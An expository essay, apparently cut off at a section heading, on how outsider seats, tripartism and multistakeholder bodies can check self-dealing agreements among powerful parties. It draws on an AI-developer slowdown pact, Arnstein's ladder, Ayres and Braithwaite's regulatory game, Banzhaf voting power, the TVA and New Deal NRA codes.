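# Outsider seats, tripartism and multistakeholder bodies as checks on agreements among the powerful

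## What is an outsider seat, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An outsider seat is a formal place, in a body that makes or runs an agreement, for people who are affected by the agreement but do not belong to the powerful parties making it. Workers' delegates have sat beside governments and employers at the International Labour Organization (ILO) since 1919. Consumer representatives sit on panels that advise energy and telephone regulators, and internet users have a committee at ICANN, the corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names. The powers of these seats vary widely, but the reasoning behind them is much the same everywhere. When powerful parties agree to restrain themselves, the agreement may serve the public, or it may serve the parties at the public's expense. Giving a seat to people who could be harmed makes self-dealing harder.

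### One meeting, two possible agreements

Suppose four companies are racing to build a product that grows more dangerous with every version. Each would slow down if the others did, but a company that slows down alone only falls behind. So they meet and agree on a pace. To enforce the deal, they tell one another what they plan to release and when, check one another's compliance, and work out how to punish any company that cheats. They could use these same arrangements to fix subscription prices, hold down engineers' pay, or decide which smaller firms may use their systems.

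AI developers came close to the first half of this story in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), asked the leading developers in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing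 down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules.

Under US antitrust law, a safety pact is hard to distinguish from a cartel. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains that a joint pause takes the form of an output restriction, an agreement among competitors to supply less, which courts ordinarily condemn without hearing any justification. The features that would make a pause work (firm commitments, duties to notify, verification, penalties for defection) would also prove an illegal agreement. A safety defence may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

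This suspicion has some historical basis. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey, one antitrust expert recalled many industry collaborations that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Most respondents opposed an exemption for AI safety cooperation. The suspicion can apply even to sincere proposals. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company proposing the slowdown was also winning the race.

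Forbidding the meeting protects customers from a cartel but leaves everyone exposed to the risks of the race between developers. Felstead observes that these risks fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. He thinks a statute ordering developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would be the cleanest way out, but also the least likely in the near term. An outsider seat instead lets the powerful parties meet, but with outsiders present.

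### Who the outsiders are

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines collusion as cooperation at the expense of "market competitors, consumers, or society". These groups lose in different ways.

Consumers pay more or get less, but each usually loses only a little, so few have reason to spend time on committee work. Workers may lose wages or jobs. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that AI companies attract researchers with ever larger pay packages. Firms that had agreed to slow down would have less reason to keep bidding. Workers in other industries have a separate stake in how employers use the technology. According to New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026), their influence depends on organising and funding worker groups to take part where the key decisions are made.

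Small competitors fear rules that only established firms can cope with. When AI companies sought a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning protection for incumbents (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Weaker states are affected by the pace of a technology but host none of the companies that set it. In the global step of Amodei's plan, the United States and other democracies negotiate with authoritarian governments, and a small country with no leading developer would have little to offer in exchange for a place at such talks. Finally, the general public includes people who never buy the product but would still suffer from an accident. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly, independent of both the companies and national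 governments, to decide on the public's behalf.

These interests conflict. Delaying the next model hurts a subscriber but benefits a bystander who fears an accident. The holder of a single "public interest" seat cannot fully represent both, so whoever chooses which outsiders to admit has already decided part of the outcome.

### The powers a seat may carry

Seats come in a few standard arrangements. Under labour tripartism, governments, employers and workers decide jointly, as at the ILO. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed regulatory tripartism, which would make a public interest group a full third party alongside the regulator and the firm. In a multistakeholder body such as ICANN, companies, civil society and often governments or technical experts share in governing. An observer may attend, and can usually receive papers or speak, but cannot vote.

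The name of the arrangement is a poor guide to what its holder can do, so it helps to look at each power separately. One neighbourhood organisation in 1960s Philadelphia had nearly all of them. It took part in Model Cities, a US federal programme that paid for plans to renew poor districts, and is among the cases in Arnstein (1969), *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*.

The weakest power is the right to attend meetings. In Philadelphia, representatives of the residents' organisation, the Area Wide Council, could go to any meeting of the city agency's committees. Access to papers lets a representative prepare. The Philadelphia residents first got officials to give them a couple of weeks to review a grant application of more than 400 pages, which officials had written without them. Residents of some other cities did not even get copies of the official federal materials. The right to speak can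 be enough when the people in charge are simply mistaken. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the overpriced local shops also gave them credit, and they and the planners replaced the lessons with a plan for credit institutions.

A minority vote goes further, at least on paper. The Area Wide Council held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, so the other six members could outvote it whenever they voted together. A member's voting power, meaning how often its vote decides the result, can therefore be zero. The council made up for this with blocking power, the ability to stop a decision by withholding consent. The agency could not send a plan to city hall until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated away their differences. Standing, the legal right to challenge a decision before a court, tribunal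 or review panel, does not require a seat. The four AI subscribers, who have no seat on any body, are trying to use it.

Finally, outsiders need money for staff and experts to make use of their other powers. The Philadelphia residents had more than $20,000 a month, which they used to pay their own organisers and planners and to give community leaders $7 a meeting. Such funding is far from standard. US federal agencies generally have no duty to subsidise or seek out under-represented groups, according to *Participation in the U.S. Administrative Process*, so participation depends on the stamina and resources of whoever turns up.

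### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein ranked arrangements of this kind on a ladder of eight rungs, according to how far citizens determine the end product. She classed the bottom two rungs as non-participation, the next three as tokenism and the top three as citizen power.

| Rung | What citizens get | One of Arnstein's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | A place on a rubber-stamp committee | City officials used minority subcommittees mostly as letterheads for urban renewal |
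| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their supposed failings | A father complained that a hospital had sent his dying baby home; an anti-poverty board offered him child-care sessions |
| 3. Informing | One-way information, often late | In Providence, an official met a complaint about unequal playgrounds with talk of costs per square foot |
| 4. Consultation | A hearing, with no assurance of any effect | New Haven officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic |
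| 5. Placation | Advice, or a few seats that the majority can outvote | Officials put hand-picked poor residents on agency boards |
| 6. Partnership | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone | Philadelphia's Area Wide Council |
| 7. Delegated power | The dominant say over a plan | Residents of one New Haven neighbourhood held 11 of 21 board seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant |
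| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of a programme | A Harlem board managed a metal foundry and planned two supermarkets |

Token seats, which lend an agreement legitimacy without giving their holders any effect on the outcome, belong in the middle of Arnstein's ladder. Arnstein thought them worse than useless, because they let the powerful claim to have considered all sides. She placed most Model Cities programmes at the placation rung or below. None of them, including Philadelphia's, could reach her top rung, because federal law gave the elected city council a final veto.

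Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder simplifies. It treats "the powerful" and "the have-nots" as two blocs when both have factions, it leaves out obstacles such as racism and weak community organisation, and a realistic version might need 150 rungs. It also ranks participation by how much power outsiders have, not by whether they end up better off. Arnstein listed the standard objections to community control, including higher cost, lower efficiency and opportunists within the community, and did not dismiss them.

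### Whom the seat-holder represents

A strong seat does outsiders little good if its occupant serves someone else. In 1967 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four senses of representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* gives a test for each. For a consumer representative on a board that approves prices, formal representation concerns how she got the position and whether consumers can remove her. This determines whether she holds the seat legitimately but gives no standard for judging how well she uses it. Symbolic representation depends on whether consumers accept her as standing for them. Substantive representation depends on whether the policies she advances serve consumers' interests. Descriptive representation depends on whether she shares the background or experience of the people she speaks for.

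One person can pass some of these tests and fail others. A federal staff study of Model Cities, which Arnstein reports, found that the residents who took part came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed, the young or the very poor. Their acceptance of a city's plan therefore showed little about what the rest of the neighbourhood wanted. A properly appointed representative can also be captured, meaning steered towards the interests of those she ought to check.

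Removal is a weak safeguard for scattered groups like consumers, who seldom know who represents them. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, describes the alternative of choosing someone who already wants what the group wants, then requiring that person to explain their decisions. This is probably the more realistic form of control for most of the outsiders discussed here.

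### What counts as success

A seat succeeds when it changes a decision or changes who gains and loses by it. Neither attendance nor participant satisfaction counts as success. In *Is Satisfaction Success?*, Coglianese (2002) cautioned against using satisfaction as a measure because people can be content with a bad policy, and because a survey of participants leaves out everyone who did not take part.

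Coglianese illustrated the first reason with two American cases in The Regulatory Review's *Satisfaction Is Not the Same as Policy Success*. In the early 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency brought car makers, oil companies and environmental groups together to negotiate standards for cleaner petrol, and every participant signed. The main additive in the new fuel, MTBE, then leaked into groundwater across the country. In the same decade California restructured its electricity market through a compromise that pleased the major players. It capped retail prices but let wholesale prices float, and when wholesale prices rose, it seriously harmed both utilities and customers. These cases show that a signature from the outsiders' representative is poor evidence that outsiders benefited. They don't show that the seats were useless, since the environmentalists agreed to the petrol rule and were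 not outvoted. Coglianese added that a rule may well be too weak if the firms it regulates are happy with it.

Outcomes are the right thing to measure, but they are awkward to measure. Woods, in *Regulatory Democracy Reconsidered*, found support in the literature for four predictions about rules that open up decisions: they could strengthen regulation by admitting neglected groups, weaken it by admitting industry, do either depending on who is better organised, or have no effect. His own results for environmental rules favour industry, since procedures that gave direct access to rulemaking reduced the costs that regulation imposed on firms, according to the paper's summary. Lower costs for firms don't necessarily hurt everyone else, because a rule can become cheaper without protecting people less. Still, the finding suggests that open access mostly helps groups with the resources to keep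 using it.

Comparisons between bodies with and without outsider seats have a selection problem. Of the first 75 Model Cities, only about fifteen came to share significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the change. If these cities then produced fairer plans, the cause might be the residents' organised pressure rather than the seats. Selection can also make seats look weaker than they are, because a regulator may grant them only where the stakes are low.

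Voting records are a poor substitute, because influence often comes before any vote. The Philadelphia residents won their powers by rewriting the participation section of the city's application, which the officials then submitted word for word. A count of later votes would miss that. One evaluation of Model Cities in the north-east found that agency staff made the major planning decisions and the boards approved them as a formality. Counting those votes would overstate the boards' influence. A unanimous vote can mean that the outsiders got what they wanted beforehand, or that nothing was left for them to decide.

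The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation* cautions that the literature may favour participation because of who writes it. The more persuasive evidence comes from specific cases, such as a draft that changed after an outsider objected, or a price or wage that moved when a seat gained or lost a power while little else changed.

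## How can a seat change an agreement, and how can it fail to?

An outsider can change an agreement by casting the deciding vote or by penalising the people who strike a bad deal. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) gives the fullest theory of how outsiders impose such penalties. It examines agreements between a regulator and a firm about how strictly to enforce a law. Both parties are powerful, and the people the law protects, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory, usually take no part in the negotiations.

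### The game between regulator and firm

Ayres and Braithwaite start from a model by the political scientist John Scholz. A factory emits sulphur, and its managers can either comply with the purpose of the pollution law or evade it. The regulator can either enforce every rule to the letter or cooperate by overlooking technical breaches when the firm cuts pollution in its own way. Scholz gives these illustrative figures for one year:

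| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed, at a cost to the firm of $2 million | 125 tons removed, at $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, at $1 million | 75 tons removed, at $3 million |

Whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by enforcing strictly. For instance, the regulator can let the firm install a cheap new process and then also insist on the scrubber the rules specify. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides follow their incentives, they remove 75 tons for $3 million, when they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

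The two sides can escape it if they keep meeting. Under a strategy called tit for tat, each cooperates until the other cheats, then retaliates until the other cooperates again. The threat works only if both care enough about the next round, which depends partly on how likely they are to have one. With Scholz's figures, each must value the next round more than half as much as the present one. An inspector can meet that condition if he expects to see the same managers every year, but not if he will probably never see them again.

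Long relationships also make corruption easier. A manager who deals with the same inspector for years has time to learn whether the inspector takes bribes, and a bribe buys more if it can be repeated. Ayres and Braithwaite note that police corruption is likewise more common in vice squads, which deal with the same brothels and gambling dens year after year, than among detectives who pursue burglars. The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors, narrow their discretion and have each agency cover many industries, but all of these also make cooperation harder.

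### Three kinds of capture

Capture begins when officials give weight to the firm's costs as well as the law's purpose. Ayres and Braithwaite call this weight α. At 0 the official cares only about the law's purpose, and at 1 only about the firm. They distinguish three possible results.

| Kind of capture | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient | Both sides cooperate | The firm evades and the regulator lets it | A loss overall |
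| Zero-sum | The firm evades and the regulator enforces strictly | The firm still evades, but the regulator relents | The firm gains, the public loses, and the balance is unclear |
| Efficient | The firm evades and the regulator enforces strictly | Both sides cooperate | Both gain |

The sulphur example shows how capture can be efficient. Suppose the redundant scrubber would remove 25 tons, which is worth $1 million to the public, and would cost the firm $2 million. An official dealing with a compliant firm could still demand it. Once she gives the firm's interests more than a third of the weight, she no longer wants to, and the firm can comply without fear of having to buy the scrubber too.

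But the same official may also go easy on cheats. If she catches the firm evading, looking away saves it $2 million and leaves the public 25 tons worse off, so she looks away once α passes one third. In this example, she becomes reasonable towards an honest firm at the same threshold, so a firm that knows she is that sympathetic will evade. With other figures the two thresholds differ, and a moderately sympathetic official can be reasonable with honest firms and tough on dishonest ones.

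### What a third player changes

Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in the negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the law. The group need not be high-minded, as long as it wants roughly what the legislature wanted. A trade union can guard a workplace safety law, and flour millers may be the best people to challenge a cosy arrangement that keeps wheat prices high.

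Giving groups the power to sue raises the price of capture, because any one of them can bring a case that a friendly regulator has dropped. The firm is safe only if it wins over the regulator and every group. If the regulator and four groups each cost $100,000 to win over, the price rises from $100,000 to $500,000, while evasion is worth no more to the firm than before. Some campaigners can't be bought at any price. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, whom they think no company would be foolish enough to try to bribe.

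An outside group with a seat can change an agreement by adding its own demand to the bargaining. Suppose the law requires a firm to remove 100 tons, the firm offers 60, the regulator asks for the full 100, and they settle at 80. A group then joins and demands 130. If the result falls halfway between the highest and lowest demands, it rises to 95, which is closer to what the law requires. The group would have to demand more than 180 tons to leave the result further from the legal requirement than before. This assumes that the group bargains as strongly as the firm, which is unlikely. A weaker group would still move the result toward the legal requirement, but by less.

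The other two powers can do harm without information. In Scholz's game, a group that cannot tell whether the firm is complying does best by demanding strict enforcement every time, because that removes an extra 25 tons whether or not the firm complies. The group then attacks honest firms along with dishonest ones, which gives firms less reason to be honest.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism for carrying out laws that a legislature had already settled. They thought a single group would be too narrow a base for writing new rules. An agreement between rival firms or states is usually closer to writing new rules, so one outsider seat probably achieves less there than the model suggests.

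### Why outsiders should be a little captured

Companies worry about a group that nobody can win over and never stops asking for more. Ayres and Braithwaite took this worry seriously. An environmental group that relies on conflict for support may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory, and union leaders can sometimes gain more votes from a glorious defeat than from a quiet settlement.

They reply that exclusion causes this behaviour. A group that seldom gets a say treats each chance as its last. It settles for symbolic victories, such as a new law that nobody enforces, because it is too weak to hold out for anything better. A group with a secure place can give way on one point to gain on another later.

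Scholz's own research seemed to point the other way. He compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found that it was less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, which is very different from sharing in decisions. Bad enforcement may also prompt workers to complain. Other studies that Ayres and Braithwaite cite suggest that weak or apathetic worker representatives are a more common problem than zealous ones.

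So Ayres and Braithwaite want both the outsiders and the regulator to care about the firm's costs. They even recommend that each side give the other's welfare half the weight. In the sulphur example, that is well above the weight at which someone would start letting cheats off. They rely on social pressure to prevent this. People who work in the same field should approve of colleagues who leave honest firms alone and shame those who go soft on cheats. Such a culture may well exist in places, but it is hard to create deliberately, and this looks like the weakest part of the theory.

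### Who guards the guardian?

Ayres and Braithwaite developed their proposal in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a response to the book, argues that they do not take the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups" seriously enough, and that giving regulatory powers to such groups is therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare.

The objection applies to the calculation above, in which four groups made capture five times as expensive. That result holds only if the firm has to win over each guardian separately. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that much capture involves no purchase. Officials often go along with firms because conflict is unpleasant, and many people come to believe that what is good for big companies is good for the country. If the regulator and all four groups come to share such a belief, a fifth group adds little protection.

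Their answer is that the guardian's role must stay contestable. They take the idea from economics, where a monopolist may keep its prices low if a competitor could easily enter the market. Similarly, a representative who sells out should have to fear a challenger from within the group or a rival group ready to take the seat. For this to work, ordinary members and other groups must be able to find out what deals the representative has agreed to.

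One of the two had tried something like this while leading the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations in the early 1980s. The federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 committees of the national standards body at a time. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" and asked for the draft standards and minutes instead, so the committee knew that a consumer representative might still turn up. The political scientist Ross Cheit disagreed, holding that only actual participation matters.

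Two points support Cheit. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that few real markets are contestable. *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* points out that outsiders also have trouble organising a challenge, because few consumers have reason to do the work, whereas regulated firms can coordinate. The reply is that a few attentive members are enough. Hardly any Australian consumers read the federation's committee reports, but some staff and executive members did, and they occasionally forced a representative out.

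Someone must also choose which group gets the seat, and a government that wants to avoid conflict can choose a docile one. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss two ways to prevent this. Political parties could say in their election programmes which groups they would seat and on what terms. Alternatively, every citizen could receive a publicly funded voucher to give to a group. The vouchers would fund the groups' work, and the groups with the most vouchers would get the seats.

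Wansley (2019) argues that powerful industries predictably fail to stop laws that gradually strengthen their opponents, and credits such laws with producing rules on climate change, air bags and toxic waste that industry had previously blocked. If this is right, some seats that look useless in their first few years may be worth keeping. But the argument is about groups that gain power over time, and many seats come with powers that never grow.

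Ayres and Braithwaite called their case for tripartism purely theoretical. They expected it to work in some institutions and fail in others, and thought that only research on each institution could show whether it worked there.

### What a vote is worth

The powers in their model do not include a vote. How much a vote adds depends on the voting rule and on who votes with whom. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures each member's share of the voting power. A member is decisive in a combination of members that could pass a motion if the motion would fail without that member's votes. The member's share is the number of combinations in which that member is decisive, divided by the total of these counts for all members.

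The ILO's annual conference makes a good first example. Each state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and adopting a labour convention takes two thirds of the votes cast. Suppose that everyone votes and that each group votes as a bloc. For every state, governments then have two votes, employers one and workers one, and a motion needs three of the four. Three combinations can pass it:

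- governments and employers
- governments and workers
- all three groups

Governments are decisive in all three combinations. Employers are decisive only when they and the governments act without the workers, because when all three groups agree, the motion would still pass if the employers left. The same is true of workers when they and the governments act without the employers. Governments are therefore decisive three times and the other two groups once each, which gives governments 3/5 of the power and employers and workers 1/5 each. Employers and workers together hold half the votes, but they cannot pass anything without governments.

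If governments disagree and split into two equal blocs, they and the other two groups form four blocs of the same size. Any three can pass a motion, so each bloc has a quarter of the power. More generally, the number of governments a motion needs depends on how the other two groups vote.

| Position of employers and workers | Governments needed to pass the motion |
|---|---|
| Both in favour | One third |
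| One in favour, one against | Five sixths |
| Both against | The motion cannot pass |

Workers can therefore block a motion that employers support if just over a sixth of governments join them. To pass a motion of their own, they need either the employers and a third of governments, or nearly all governments.

A company board with 12 seats, four of them for workers, is a starker example of the same thing. (German law requires a one-third share for workers at many medium-sized companies.) A simple majority is seven votes. If the other eight members vote together, they can pass anything, and the workers have no voting power. But if the eight are divided, the workers decide the outcome whenever between three and six of them are in favour. If each of the eight voted by tossing a coin, this would happen in 82% of votes. The value of the workers' seats therefore depends mostly on how united the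 other members are, and members who own or manage the same company have good reason to settle their differences before the meeting.

If the requirement rises to nine votes, the other eight members can no longer act alone. The four workers then have a veto and half the voting power, as long as they vote as a bloc. If they vote independently, the majority needs to persuade only one of them, which is often the easiest way to defeat a veto. The majority bloc is then decisive in 15 combinations and each worker in one, so the workers' combined share of voting power falls from a half to 4/19, or about a fifth.

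Even a reliable veto can only block proposals. It would help workers on this board resist a factory closure that needed the board's approval, but it could not get them a pay rise. The index also leaves out who writes the motions, which may matter more than the votes.

### Influence without a vote

Turning up in person seems to help. When the US government froze wages and prices in 1971, businesses and unions could ask the agency in charge for exceptions. A study by Robert Kagan, cited by Ayres and Braithwaite, found that applicants who came in person were twice as likely to get an accommodating answer as those who wrote. Applicants with better cases may have been more willing to make the trip, but the difference appeared for small businesses, giant corporations and unions alike, and officials plausibly find it harder to dismiss someone sitting opposite them.

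Outsiders often know things that the powerful parties do not. Suppose an inspector and the owner of a nursing home agree on a way to stop food going cold before it reaches the residents. The inspector comes back once a year, but the residents eat there every day, so only they can tell whether the arrangement is working. When an outsider passes on such knowledge, the regulator can't easily claim ignorance. Some regulators welcome pressure from outsiders. Ayres and Braithwaite report that officials who want to get tough with a firm without spoiling their relations with it often leak information to campaigners, who then press the agency to act.

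Going to court is slower and more expensive than negotiating, and it leaves the decision to a judge. Ayres and Braithwaite expected groups with a seat in the negotiations to sue only as a last resort. But they thought these groups had to be able to sue, because a firm can safely ignore the objections of a group that has no way to pursue them.

Bodies that cannot punish rule-breakers can still use publicity against them. Scott's *The regulatory state and beyond* describes British research on bodies as different as the prisons inspectorate, the ombudsman and the National Audit Office, none of which had formal powers to punish the public bodies they found breaking the rules. They gave advice, sometimes issued a warning, and then used the media to name and shame. Scott regards this as a makeshift because it depends on privately owned media taking an interest and on the offender fearing bad publicity.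 Braithwaite later proposed something similar for poor countries, where the state struggles against powerful corporations on its own, with a network of other organisations adding to the pressure. Outsiders who promise confidentiality in return for a seat give up much of this power, and may have been better placed to raise the alarm before they joined.

Finally, outsiders can threaten to walk out. This works when the insiders need the outsiders' participation, as when a government tolerates a pact between competitors only as long as consumers help run it. The threat has to be believable, but an outsider who leaves loses the papers, the contacts and the chance to object next time. Contestability weakens the threat further, because the rival group that keeps a representative honest can also replace her when she resigns in protest, and the insiders will prefer a rival who complains less.

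### Deciding somewhere else

All these powers apply only in a particular forum, and the powerful parties can move to a different one, which is called displacement. A firm that dislikes an inspector's decision can go to the inspector's supervisor, then to the head of the agency, then to a politician. Ayres and Braithwaite hoped that tripartism would discourage improper deals at every level. But a union representative's right to attend a factory inspection does not extend to a private meeting between the firm and the minister.

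Banning private meetings would be impractical and probably unwise. People often negotiate better in pairs, and outsiders need to talk among themselves too. Ayres and Braithwaite accept private talks as long as any resulting deal comes back to the full group for open discussion. This is a sensible rule, but the discussion is a formality if the deal comes back on the last afternoon, with both powerful parties already committed. The outsiders need time, such as a month before the deadline, to check the figures and propose changes.

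Seating some outsiders can also shut out others. When the US Environmental Protection Agency began to negotiate rules directly with industry and public interest groups, many observers thought this was an improvement on years of litigation. Ayres and Braithwaite note that critics complained the process had the features of a closed shop.

### Relying on the people one is meant to check

A consumer representative who sees only the industry's cost figures can question the industry's conclusions, but she can hardly dispute the costs. If only the firm's experts understand the product, she has to take their word for what is feasible. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that tripartism would not work where the weaker party had no power base and no information of its own, and that the state should pay for outsiders to hire technical consultants.

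Funding creates a similar problem. If the body pays for its outsiders' travel and staff, those who control the budget can punish a troublesome representative without saying so. Public funding makes outsiders depend on the government instead of firms, and the government may be a party to the agreement. Membership fees are safer, but while unions can usually collect them, groups that speak for consumers or the general public often cannot.

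### Co-optation

The sociologist Philip Selznick described a subtler failure in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The US government founded the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor farming region. The agency's leaders promised to work through local people and institutions instead of ruling from Washington. Selznick called much of what followed co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to itself.

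Co-optation took two forms at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). In formal co-optation, outsiders get visible places and share the work and the responsibility, but gain no power. Local farmers' associations, for example, helped carry out the TVA's fertiliser programme but did not set its policy. In informal co-optation, an organisation quietly gives real influence to a group strong enough to hurt it. The TVA left most of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most say. These allies defended the TVA politically. In exchange, it sided with them against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers and conserve soil, and it gave up its plan to keep wide strips of public land around its reservoirs.

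The Tennessee case was only partly one of token seats. The farmers' associations had places without power, as Arnstein would have recognised, but the organised farm interests did change the TVA's policy, and much of the harm fell on tenants and black farmers. Bringing in outsiders can therefore have a large effect and still do harm, if those who gain influence already had some.

Insiders have long understood that a weak watchdog can be useful to them. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) quotes an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision of the railways, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only what one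 interested observer expected to happen, though scholars have often cited it as proof that the railways had captured the commission. They think that people diagnose capture far too easily.

The same caution applies to co-optation. A consumer representative who votes for a price rise may have gone over to the industry, or may have looked at the costs and found the rise justified. Ayres and Braithwaite's model suggests watching what she does when the firms break the agreement. If she has merely learned to be reasonable, she will still be willing to expose them or take them to court. Some seats may go years without such a test, and until then it can be very hard to tell co-optation from reasonableness.

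## What happened when consumers and workers were seated inside legal cartels?

In June 1933, with the Depression near its worst, the US Congress agreed to exempt industries from the antitrust laws if they wrote a "code of fair competition" and the president approved it. Employers wanted an end to price cutting, unions wanted higher pay and shorter hours, and the government hoped that both would revive the economy. The codes turned many industries into legal cartels, groups of competitors that jointly hold up prices or limit output. Workers and consumers each had an official board representing them. Workers gained something, though more from terms written into the law than from their board. Consumers gained little, and most of it came late.

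On paper, the National Industrial Recovery Act protected outsiders fairly well. According to the text in the International Labour Office's *National Recovery Measures in the United States* (1933), the president could approve a code only if the association behind it truly represented the industry and the code was not designed to promote monopoly. He could attach conditions to protect consumers, competitors or employees. Every code had to recognise workers' right to bargain collectively, and employers had to keep to the maximum hours and minimum pay he approved. Consumers had no such guaranteed terms and depended on what the president chose to demand.

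### How an industry got its code

The National Recovery Administration (NRA), a new agency led by the retired general Hugh Johnson, handled the codes. Taylor's *Deconstructing the Monolith* (2019) describes the official procedure, which not every industry followed. The industry's trade association wrote the first draft. An NRA deputy administrator checked that it contained the compulsory labour terms, then sent it to the Industrial, Labor and Consumers' Advisory Boards and to the agency's lawyers and economists. Staff from all of these groups met a small group from the industry in Washington. The NRA then held a public hearing, where anyone who had filed a proposal for a specific change at least a day earlier could testify.

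After the hearing, the deputy and the industry bargained informally over the objections, sometimes for weeks. The boards gave written opinions on the final draft, which went to Johnson with the deputy's report. Roosevelt signed each code himself until the end of 1933, when he handed that power to the NRA's administrator.

The boards could therefore see drafts, speak and put objections on file, but they could not vote on a code or block it. The industry could do both, because its members or their delegates had to approve the amended text. The deputy administrator largely decided how much a consumer objection counted. Skocpol and Finegold (1982), in *State Capacity and Economic Intervention in the Early New Deal*, report that nearly all the deputies came from business, and some came from the industry they were negotiating with. The industries also controlled most of the information about their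 own costs and output, and the government had few experienced officials who could check it.

Whoever had the power to approve a code could get changes to it, but the advisory boards had no comparable leverage. Roosevelt attached thirteen conditions to the first code, which covered cotton textiles, and the industry accepted them within about a week. One condition barred mills from raising only their lowest wages to the new minimum and leaving everyone else's pay unchanged.

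### Who ran the codes

Once a code was in force, a committee called a code authority ran it. It collected statistics, helped with enforcement and recommended ways to stabilise prices and balance production with demand. The National Archives' *Records of the National Recovery Administration [NRA]* counts 757 of these bodies. Members of the industry chose who sat on them, and the government added one or two representatives without a vote. The Industrial Advisory Board, made up of leading businessmen, usually nominated the government's representatives.

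Few code authorities under the National Recovery Administration (NRA) included outsiders. The North Carolina History Project's *National Recovery Administration* reports that labour was represented on less than 10% of them and consumers on less than 2%, but it names no source. Skocpol and Finegold give nearly the same figures, taken from page 61 of Ellis Hawley's *The New Deal and the Problem of Monopoly* (1966), but they put the consumer figure at 2% and apply both figures only to the code authorities first established. The figures are therefore best read as describing the early NRA, though they leave little doubt that industry was in charge.

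The exceptions were mostly in industries where workers already had strong unions. Clothing manufacturers invited Sidney Hillman, president of the Amalgamated Clothing Workers, to the meeting where they began their code. The International Labour Office singled out the coat and suit code as remarkable for giving trade unionists representation. No consumer organisation had a comparable presence in any industry.

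### What the Consumers' Advisory Board objected to

The consumers' board opposed both open and indirect price fixing. During a fight over rules against selling below cost, Time's *Codes for Counters* reported that the board's head, Mary Harriman Rumsey, had denounced the entire fair-practice section of the retail code. At a hearing on lumber, the board called for an end to fixed minimum prices.

Many codes fixed prices less directly, through a system called open-price filing. Under the cement code, a company had to report any price change five days in advance, and the code authority could show the new price to its competitors. They could then match a cut before it took effect, so a company would gain few customers by making one. The National Grange, a farmers' organisation, counted 438 codes with some form of price filing, according to the index to the Senate Finance Committee's *Investigation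 of the National Recovery Administration*, the record of its 1935 hearings. At the same hearings, Thomas Blaisdell, then the director of another government consumer office, presented letters about identical bids for fire hose. He argued that industries which refused to compete should accept government control of their salaries, bonuses and profits.

According to Frances Perkins, Roosevelt's labour secretary, the board was also badly organised. In an oral history at Columbia University, she called the whole consumer arrangement confused and said it never worked the way its counterpart in the farm programme did. The board's strongest member was the economist Leon Henderson, who knew more than Rumsey and was more aggressive, but at first he worked there only part time. The board had to persuade the agency it was criticising, whereas later consumer advocates often had a budget and a right to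 go to court.

### Clarence Darrow's review

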